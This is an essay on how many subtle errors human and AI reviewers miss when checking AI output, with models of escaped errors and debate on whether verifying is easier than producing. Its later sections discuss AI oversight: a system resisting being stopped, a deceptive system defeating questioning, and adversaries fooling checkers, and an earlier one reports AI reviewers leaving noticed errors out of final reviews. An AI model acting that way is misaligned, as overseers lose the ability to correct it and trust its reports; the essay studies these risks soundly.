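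Citation errors most resemble the errors that people struggle to catch in AI output, because the reviewer has to open another document. On the astrophysics papers, a system that always fetched and read the cited papers found 47 percent of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 27 percent. One of the others could have fetched the papers but never did. An AI reviewer, like a person, can miss an error because it never looks at the source. On the machine learning papers, the system that read the cited papers had no advantage, probably because the models' training had already covered that literature well.

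Instructions affect how many errors AI reviewers find, as they do for people. In astrophysics, a coding agent found 29 percent of the errors when researchers asked it in one sentence to write a referee report, and 61 percent when they gave it detailed instructions. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran its own scripts to check the numbers. In the older models tested on conference submissions, a short instruction to verify claims raised detection from 12.1 to 22.2 percent. Half of the reviews that these models wrote from text alone described figures they had never received.

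AI reviewers, like human software inspectors, can also notice errors and fail to report them. Some of the errors that the best system in *ProReviewer* missed had appeared in its working notes but not in its final review. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found no sign of another human habit, satisfaction of search, which would make a system more likely to miss a subtle error when the same paper contained a blatant one. But the study couldn't test whether the presence of other errors had any effect, because every faulty copy had four errors.

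Poorly disguised errors may have inflated these results. In *Beyond Imitation*, 34 percent of the planted contradictions that raters checked didn't fit with the neighbouring sentences, yet AI reviewers still did relatively poorly.

Reviewers catch bugs in code more reliably when the code alone is enough to show that it is wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with one planted bug in each of five functions. AI reviewers found every textbook bug, such as a leap-year rule that mishandles centuries, in every run. Other bugs broke a professional convention, for example by calculating tax at a flat rate instead of by bracket. The AI reviewers found anywhere from none to all of these, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. A human reviewer who didn't know the convention would have the same difficulty, and the remedy is to tell the reviewer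 what the code should do.

### Using one AI system to check another

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that a language model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7 percent.

The different model may have been a better reviewer. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit came from using a different model or a capable one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. Song also excluded some of his own records because he couldn't confirm where they came from. He used a program to match each finding to the planted errors by location and keywords, and it may have miscounted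 some.

Of the errors that at least one kind of reviewer found, both kinds found 41 percent. But two AI models may be less independent than they look. In a study of more than 350 language models that Song cites, two models that both got a question wrong on one set of tests gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made the same mistakes more often.

### People and AI reviewers together

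Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The experiments covered many kinds of task, not just checking for errors.

In the OpenAI study, contractors who worked with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and they reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. In breast screening, arbitrators also rejected many of an AI reader's false alarms, but they dismissed some cancers it had correctly flagged.

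The X-ray experiments suggest that people may also find different errors than agents do. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, whereas the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. Excluding errors that an agent or person caught in their own work, the person and the lead agent each made 18 percent of the catches in the first experiment. In the second, the person made 8 percent, compared with 25 percent for the lead agent and 42 percent for the cogs. In the third, the person made 18 percent and the lead agent 22 percent. The person mostly contributed by noticing errors and fixed only one directly.

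The radiology proofreading test gives a rough range for how many errors a person and a model might miss together. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, found 82.7 percent of the seeded errors, slightly more than the 80.0 percent that the less senior group found. If GPT-4 and a radiologist from that group missed errors independently, together they would miss 0.173 × 0.200, or 3.5 percent. If the radiologist also missed every error that GPT-4 missed, they would miss 17.3 percent, no better than GPT-4 alone. The published rates aren't enough to tell where a real pair would fall between these two figures. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, about a seventh of the fastest person's time, so using it might be worthwhile even if the gain were small.

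The result may not carry over to harder errors. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* that two later models, given no worked examples, failed to detect clinically important errors in radiology reports.

An AI system can also sort through another program's warnings before a person sees them. The same radiology review describes a commercial tool that flagged 898 reports for confusing left and right. Only 36 percent of the flags were correct, which would leave a person about 575 false alarms to dismiss. A newer AI system judged 97.4 percent of these reports correctly from the text alone, and 98.3 percent when it also had the images. These figures cover only the flagged reports. If the first tool missed an error, neither the newer system nor the person would have checked that report.

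## Estimating how many subtle AI errors careful reviewers miss

Few experiments have counted the subtle errors that remain after careful people check AI work, but the detection rates from other fields allow a rough estimate:

escaped errors = outputs × error rate × [u + (1 − u) × m₁ × m₂]

The error rate is the share of outputs that contain a subtle error, and u is the share of those errors that no reviewer could find from the material given. The first reviewer misses a share m₁ of the remaining errors, and the second misses a share m₂ of the errors the first one missed. With only one reviewer, m₂ is 1.

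Suppose an AI system summarises a report and gets a figure wrong. If the reviewer has only the summary, the error counts towards u, because rereading the summary won't reveal it. If the reviewer has the report but doesn't look up the figure, the error is an ordinary miss. Extra reviewers can reduce ordinary misses, but u falls only if reviewers get more material to check the work against.

The formula assumes that each faulty output has one error and that someone fixes it properly if either reviewer finds it. This is slightly optimistic. In breast screening, for example, arbitrators sometimes overrule a reader who correctly flagged a cancer.

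### A worked example

In this illustrative example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, and 50 of them (5 percent) contain a subtle error. Five of those errors (10 percent) are impossible for any reviewer to find, and each reviewer misses 40 percent of the other 45.

| Reviewers | Findable errors missed | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| One | 45 × 0.4 = 18 | 23 |
| Two, independent | 18 × 0.4 = 7.2 | about 12 |
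| Two, highly dependent | 18 × 0.7 = 12.6 | about 18 |

The 0.7 in the last row comes from Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence. An independent second reviewer catches about 11 more errors, compared with about 5 for a highly dependent one. Adding more reviewers cannot bring the total below 5.

These are averages, and with one reviewer, chance alone could easily put the number of missed errors in a batch anywhere from 14 to 32. A company that counted 15 one month and 30 the next would have little reason to think its reviewers had changed.

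The 5 percent error rate is close to an older measurement. In *What's Going On With Me*, GPT-4 turned hospital discharge letters into letters patients could understand, and 31 of the 860 sentences (3.6 percent) were medically wrong. The rate ranged from 2.5 to 4.5 percent depending on the patient's condition. Some of those errors may not have been subtle, and newer models may make fewer. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per sentence or per letter. If 3.6 percent of sentences are wrong and the errors fall at random, about half of 20-sentence letters contain at least one.

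### Low, middle and high cases

Earlier measurements give a range for the miss rate and for the dependence between reviewers, which both affect the estimate more than the choice of 1,000 outputs does. All three cases below still assume 50 errors.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors no reviewer could find (u) | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| One reviewer's miss rate for the rest | 20% | 45% | 70% |
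| Second reviewer's miss rate for what the first missed | 24% | 67% | 85% |
| Errors that escape one reviewer | 12 | 25 | 38 |
| Errors that escape two reviewers | 5 | 19 | 34 |
| Outputs that are right after one reviewer | 98.8% | 97.5% | 96.2% |

The low case describes reviewers who know which items to check and have something to check them against. Hospital pharmacists missed 21 percent of dispensing errors, and nurses whose checklist told them to verify the patient's identity missed 20 percent of wrong-patient errors. The beginners in Chauvin's study missed 14 percent of omissions with their item-by-item tool, but they also wrongly flagged 39 percent of the complete topics.

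The middle case is skilled people who know the general kind of error to look for and have to reason about the work. Braz's code reviewers missed 46 percent of the planted flaws after learning that the researchers cared about security, and Panko's participants, working alone, missed 37 percent of spreadsheet errors.

In the high case, people read the whole document to judge its merits, without a checklist. The *BMJ* reviewers failed to report 67 to 71 percent of major errors, and 78 percent of doctors didn't report a misplaced eye examination in a radiology report. Cole's readers did worse, missing 95 percent of the discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

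For the second reviewer, the low and high cases use Swain and Guttmann's formulas for low and high dependence. The middle case assumes that the second reviewer copies the first reviewer 40 percent of the time, about the middle of the range that fitted the radiology studies.

The values of u are the weakest part of the estimate because nobody has measured it for AI output. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by every AI system, though an expert who knew what the papers should contain might have found them. If the Swiss figure for invisible cancers holds in the Netherlands, about 13 percent of the cancers in Coolen's study were invisible at screening. In a task where reviewers see only the finished answer, u could be far higher than 20 percent.

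Three times as many errors escape in the high case as in the low one, but the share of outputs that are right after checking hardly differs. A manager who sees 96 percent in one office and 99 percent in another might not guess that reviewers catch 24 percent of the errors in the first and 76 percent in the second.

In the middle case, halving the AI's error rate would cut the escaped errors from 25 to 13, if reviewers still caught the same share. Halving the reviewer's miss rate would cut them to 15. Adding a second reviewer would cut them only to 19, and that reviewer would have to read all 1,000 outputs to catch about seven more errors.

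### Comparing the estimate with direct measurements

Biro's experiment, in which doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients, is the best available check on these figures. The doctors missed 67 percent of the faulty drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. They therefore missed two-thirds to three-quarters of the errors, close to the 76 percent that one reviewer misses in the high case. The high case is based on peer review and radiology reports, so this agreement gives it some independent support.

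Other direct measurements are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. This 88 percent reduction is better than the low case. The radiologists who proofread reports missed 11 to 20 percent of errors.

The difference probably comes from the information the checker had. A doctor who was at the consultation remembers what the patient said, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. The low case may therefore apply to work describing events that reviewers witnessed or work they can check against a source, while the high case applies to fluent replies that people edit while doing another job.

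*For the record* says that omissions may be especially hard to spot. The doctors in Biro's study missed many omissions, but they missed at least as large a share of other errors. AI reviewers do seem to find omissions harder. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, language models checking AI-written clinical notes were much worse at noticing missing content than wrong content. The researchers varied what the models checked, how they answered, the number of votes and the wording of the prompt, and also let a program rewrite the prompt. Each change only traded misses for false alarms and barely improved the models' ability to tell good notes from bad ones.

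An AI system may be a good second reviewer for some errors and a poor one for others. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the strongest systems missed 27 to 43 percent of the errors graded as subtle. In the middle case, if such a system missed 35 percent of the errors that a person missed, 12 errors would remain, compared with 19 after review by two people. But if the errors were mostly omissions, the AI system might catch few of them.

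### When the AI makes fewer errors

Better models make fewer mistakes, but people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose the error rate in the worked example falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, leaving 5 errors in 1,000 outputs. If the reviewer still misses 40 percent of the findable ones, 2.3 errors will escape. Wolfe and colleagues found that the miss rate roughly doubled when targets went from one picture in ten to one in a hundred. If the reviewer's miss rate also doubles, to 80 percent, 4.1 errors will escape. Either way, far fewer errors escape than the original 23.

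A smaller improvement could do harm. If the error rate halves to 2.5 percent and reviewers respond by approving everything unread, all 25 errors will escape, compared with 23 before. For more errors to escape than before, the miss rate would have to rise from 40 percent to above 91 percent. That is an extreme change, but some of the people Dissanayake's team interviewed said they had stopped checking.

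A company may also use a better system for more work. With ten times as many outputs, an error rate of 0.5 percent and a miss rate of 80 percent, 41 errors would go undetected, nearly twice as many as with the worse system.

### How long is it worth checking?

People might also check a reliable system less because longer checking isn't worth their time. In the independent preprint *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out what a reviewer would do if they weighed this trade-off perfectly.

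In the model, each draft contains an error with probability q. The search follows the same law as in factory inspection, so the chance of still not having found an error after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find one. An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. An error that escapes costs somebody c minutes later on. Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average:

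q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R) / κ > 1

The left side shrinks as checking goes on, because the reviewer is more and more likely to have found any error already. The reviewer should stop when it reaches 1, which is when

q × e^(−V/κ) = κ / (c − R)

The left side is now the escape rate, the chance that the draft has an error the reviewer hasn't found. The right side doesn't contain q, so the escape rate doesn't depend on how often the AI makes mistakes, unless mistakes are so rare that checking isn't worth starting.

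Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, the repair time (R) at 10 minutes and the time lost to an escaped error (c) at 600 minutes. The threshold κ / (c − R) is then 5/590, or about 0.85 percent.

| AI's error rate | Minutes of checking per draft | Share of errors missed | Errors that escape per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 3% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 8% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 17% | 8.5 |
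| 1% | 0.8 | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 5 |

As the AI improves from a 30 percent error rate to 1 percent, the reviewer saves 17 minutes per draft and the finished work gets no better. The reviewer misses a larger share of errors because they deliberately spend less time checking, which is a different cause from the prevalence effect. To reduce escaped errors, an organisation could make checking faster, for example by having the AI give the page number for every figure. If κ fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, the escape rate would halve.

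The model assumes that longer checking can find every error. If no amount of checking can find a share u of the errors, the same calculation gives an escape rate of u × q plus the threshold. With u at 10 percent, reducing the AI's error rate q from 5 percent to 1 percent would lower the escape rate from 1.35 to 0.95 percent, so a better AI would make the work somewhat more accurate as well as faster.

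Lijo also calculates what happens if the reviewer misjudges the AI's error rate. A reviewer who underestimates it by a factor of ten saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors. When the harm from those errors is counted in minutes, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by a factor of ten loses only 7 minutes per draft, so it's better to trust the AI too little than too much.

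The constant escape rate depends on the search law. When Lijo tried others, the escape rate changed with the AI's error rate. In a version where the reviewer stops at the first error found, the escape rate is slightly higher with a better AI (0.84 percent at an error rate of 2 percent, compared with 0.60 percent at 30 percent). Trusting the AI too much did not improve the reviewer's work in any version. The model leaves out false alarms. It also leaves out cases where a reviewer looks straight at an error without recognising it, which account for many human misses.

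### A test with an AI reviewer

Lijo tested parts of the model, but only on an AI reviewer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked one-page briefs that gave nine financial figures for three companies. Some briefs had one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. With those values, looking up all nine lines saves time on average if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contain an error.

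When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96 percent of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2 percent, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 10 percent and above, it looked up everything in every review, and no errors escaped. The experiment couldn't test the prediction of a constant escape rate because nine lookups were enough to find every planted error.

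As predicted, the model missed more errors when it was led to trust the drafts too much. In 40 reviews, the researcher told the model that 3 percent of drafts were wrong when 30 percent were, and the model made no lookups in 29 of them. A wrong figure remained in 22.5 percent of these briefs, compared with none when the model was told the true rate. In a third set of 40 reviews, the model was also warned to treat the stated error rate as unverified. In 26 of those, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. Across the three sets, the model corrected the figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors only when it hadn't looked up such a line.

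People's instructions don't state their costs, and Lijo says the experiment shows nothing directly about people. The closest human evidence in the paper comes from Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5 percent of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those given GPT-4 and a prompting overview were right 60 percent of the time and took 26.2 minutes. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have sensibly decided not to spend long on a low-stakes exercise.

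### How many clean audits show that an error rate is low?

A reviewer who wants to stop checking needs evidence that the AI's error rate is below the threshold. One way to get it is to audit a random sample of outputs and find no errors. If the error rate is q, the chance that k outputs are all correct is (1 − q)^k. This chance falls to 5 percent when k is about 3/q, so after that many audits with no errors, the reviewer can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below q.

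| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 0.85% (Lijo's example) | 352 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A system that barely meets the standard will almost always fail this test, because the sample will usually contain at least one error. Even if the true error rate is 0.1 percent, the chance that all 352 audits are clean is only about 70 percent.

These numbers also hold only if auditors miss nothing. If they miss 46 percent of errors, as the single reviewer in the worked example does, they need about 650 clean audits instead of 352. Auditing more outputs won't reveal errors that auditors can't find from the material they have.

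Claude Haiku 5.5, which wrote the drafts, made no mistakes of its own in 140 attempts at the simple financial briefs. This puts its error rate below about 2.1 percent, so by Lijo's prices nobody needed to review these briefs. The result applies only to that kind of brief, and an organisation would have to measure the error rate again for a different task or a new model.

In another independent preprint, *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) proves a related result about calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The rarer a model's errors, the more answers an auditor must check against known solutions to detect poor calibration. The number needed to detect a mismatch as large as the error rate itself grows roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the error rate. Wang also proves that no method, including asking another AI model to judge, can guarantee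 a good estimate of calibration without knowing any of the right answers.

### Running tests, taking time and asking for sources

Most of the measured rates come from people who read something once and had no other way to check it. People checking AI work can often do more. In Dissanayake's experiment, people readily identified faulty code when it failed automatic checks. A programmer can ask the AI to write more tests, and an accountant can rebuild a total from the original invoices. These methods can catch errors that a reader would overlook, but if the AI writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding.

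More time helps when the difficulty is searching for errors. The *BMJ* reviewers and Cole's readers could have found many more errors if someone had paid them to check every number. Sources make some errors possible to find and others quicker to find. An AI system can easily cite a source for every claim, but the reviewer still has to open the sources.

Language models can also help reviewers find errors. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 essay by Jan Leike, describes an OpenAI experiment in which people found 50 percent more flaws when a language model wrote criticisms for them. If a reviewer would otherwise catch 40 percent of errors, a 50 percent improvement would raise that to 60 percent.

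In a talk called *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people often overlook subtle bugs in a large program, but that judging a bug someone else has pointed out is much easier. This matches the results from the FAA's crack panels, where the median inspector stopped at only 49 percent of the cracked rivets but correctly judged 93 percent of the ones they stopped at. If an AI system pointed out 70 percent of the errors and people confirmed 93 percent of those, they would catch 65 percent of the errors without searching themselves. Real reviewers might do worse, especially if most of the AI's warnings were false alarms.

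### Volume, blind spots and work the reviewer couldn't do

The measured detection rates also seem too high for AI work, because AI errors tend to be fluently written and, as Wen's experiment suggests, training a model to please people can make its wrong answers more convincing.

The amount of work also puts pressure on reviewers to check quickly. Lijo reanalyses GDPval, an OpenAI test based on tasks from real jobs. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. Even if an AI system produced perfect work instantly, a company that reviewed every output this carefully would get through its work only 3.7 times as fast. A manager who expects a larger speedup has to accept quicker checks or leave some work unchecked.

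Errors may also be harder to catch when the same model writes every report, because the reports may share a mistake and agree with each other. Different people make different mistakes, so a reviewer has some chance of noticing that one person's report contradicts another's. A reader commenting on Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* argues that science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that this works less well if closely related models do most of the work. The commenter adds that reviewers can't simply pick out the doubtful parts and check those, because every part of a project involves judgement, from how to arrange the code to which results to plot.

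The hardest case is work that the reviewer couldn't have done. As a task moves beyond the reviewer's knowledge, the share of errors they can't find grows. If that share, u in the worked example, rises from 10 to 50 percent, one reviewer will miss 35 of the 50 errors, and two independent reviewers will still miss 29. Extra reviewers with the same training add little. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says that people can still read and understand what current models produce, and that nobody has solved the problem of overseeing models when they can't. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger agrees that this is the crucial problem.

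### Is judging easier than producing?

These disagreements reflect a more general one about whether judging work is easier than producing it. If it is, people can safely hand over many tasks that they couldn't do as well themselves.

Leike argues in a 2022 essay that judging work is easier than doing it in many fields. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and customers can compare phones without being able to build one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check.

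Leike's main example from research is the AI conference NeurIPS. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept 77 percent of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time. Committees can also agree that a paper is good when both have missed its errors, and experiments suggest that reviewers report only about a quarter to a third of planted errors.

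In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the claim that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. He thinks this intuition comes from NP problems, which are roughly those whose solutions are easy to check, and that they are little evidence about other problems. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop.

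A commenter replies that this matters only for awkward cases. If someone asks for a program that stops and receives one that is too hard to check, they can ask for a simpler one. Similarly, a manager could refuse any AI work that came without tests or sources. Wentworth answers that this fails against an opponent trying to fool the checker, because the opponent will look for work that seems easy to check but isn't.

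Wentworth also argues that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter says the same would be true of writing papers, and that handing work to AI requires only a reasonable chance of catching a problem.

The measured rates support both positions, because a reviewer can be very likely to catch some errors and very unlikely to catch all of them. Suppose an AI system makes 20 separate mistakes, and a reviewer has an independent 54 percent chance of catching each one. The chance of missing all 20 is about one in five million, but the chance of catching all 20 is only about one in 225,000, and the reviewer will miss about nine on average. That may be good enough for deciding whether to keep using a system or for discouraging a dishonest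 contractor, but not if a single missed error could cause a disaster.

Even a reviewer who can confirm every problem an AI critic points out can't tell whether the critic has found them all. Another reader raises this objection to the commenter, who had said that a correct claim of a security flaw in code is usually easy to verify. The commenter had looked at entries to a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it. Wentworth replies that people wouldn't notice the examples that are hardest to recognise, so failing to find any is weak evidence that they are rare. The commenter suggests looking in fields where people can eventually settle the question, such as software security, where someone can prove a claimed flaw by carrying out the attack.

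Leike accepts some of these limits. In his 2022 essay, he writes that work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge. Reviewers also can't safely run code that might contain an attack, and he thinks rewriting such code could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, on how easy it is to check solutions. He believes Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, and says that if he shared that belief, he would expect handing work to AI to succeed in general.

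### Correcting an AI system after deployment

The same question arises for plans that rely on people to correct an AI while it is running. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd argues for building the first AGI (an AI with general abilities like a person's) to follow instructions instead of acting on its own understanding of human values. People wouldn't have to specify their values perfectly in advance. They could tell the AI to be honest, ask how it would interpret commands, have it check with them before doing anything important, and shut it down and change it if they didn't like the answers. Herd thinks this depends on a slow takeoff, in which AI takes months or years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

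People who use this method have one advantage over most reviewers because they know what they meant. If someone asks for higher sales of one product and the AI proposes a plan that would ruin the sales of another, that person should see the problem quickly. A misunderstanding is also easier to notice when the AI is asked to explain its plan beforehand than in the finished work.

Correction works better when reviewers have more chances to notice a mistake. If the system repeats a mistake in five tasks and the reviewer has an independent 54 percent chance of catching it each time, the chance of catching it at least once is 98 percent. With the 24 percent detection rate of the high case, it is 75 percent. After catching the mistake, the reviewer can correct the system and recheck its earlier work. Repetition doesn't help if the reviewer can't recognise the mistake.

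Actions that nobody can undo get only one check. If the system proposes 1,000 such actions and ten rest on a misunderstanding, a reviewer with the miss rates in the worked example would approve four or five of those ten. Herd's instruction to check before doing anything important therefore prevents only the errors that the check catches. For these actions, it would be worth paying for independent reviewers, tests in a simulation, and time to look things up.

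Asking an AI system questions helps only if its answers are informative. Herd says the approach won't work if the system is already deceptive at its core. In that case, a person who catches half of the ordinary mistakes may catch far fewer of the deliberate ones.

In a later essay, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd still favours the approach but now considers it harder. A system trained to complete its latest instruction has a reason to resist being stopped or given a new one, since either would keep it from finishing. Noticing the error wouldn't then be enough to correct it. Herd suggests giving the system a ranked list of standing orders, with shutting down on request first, staying open to new instructions second and the current task third, though he says this feels like a clumsy hack. He also worries that people could trick the system into obeying someone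 who has no authority over it, that its other training goals could interfere, and that the people giving the instructions could be foolish or malicious.

Herd's condition that AI must improve slowly fits the estimate. While people understand the work, more time, better sources and independent checks can reduce the number of errors they miss. Once the system does work that its overseers can't follow, most of its errors belong to u, and people can correct only those whose consequences they notice. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people need to build an AI researcher about as capable as themselves, check its work while they can still understand it, and have it work out how to align its successors, so they don't have to oversee a vastly superior system directly. Reviewers would then be checking alignment research, where a subtle error could affect every later system.
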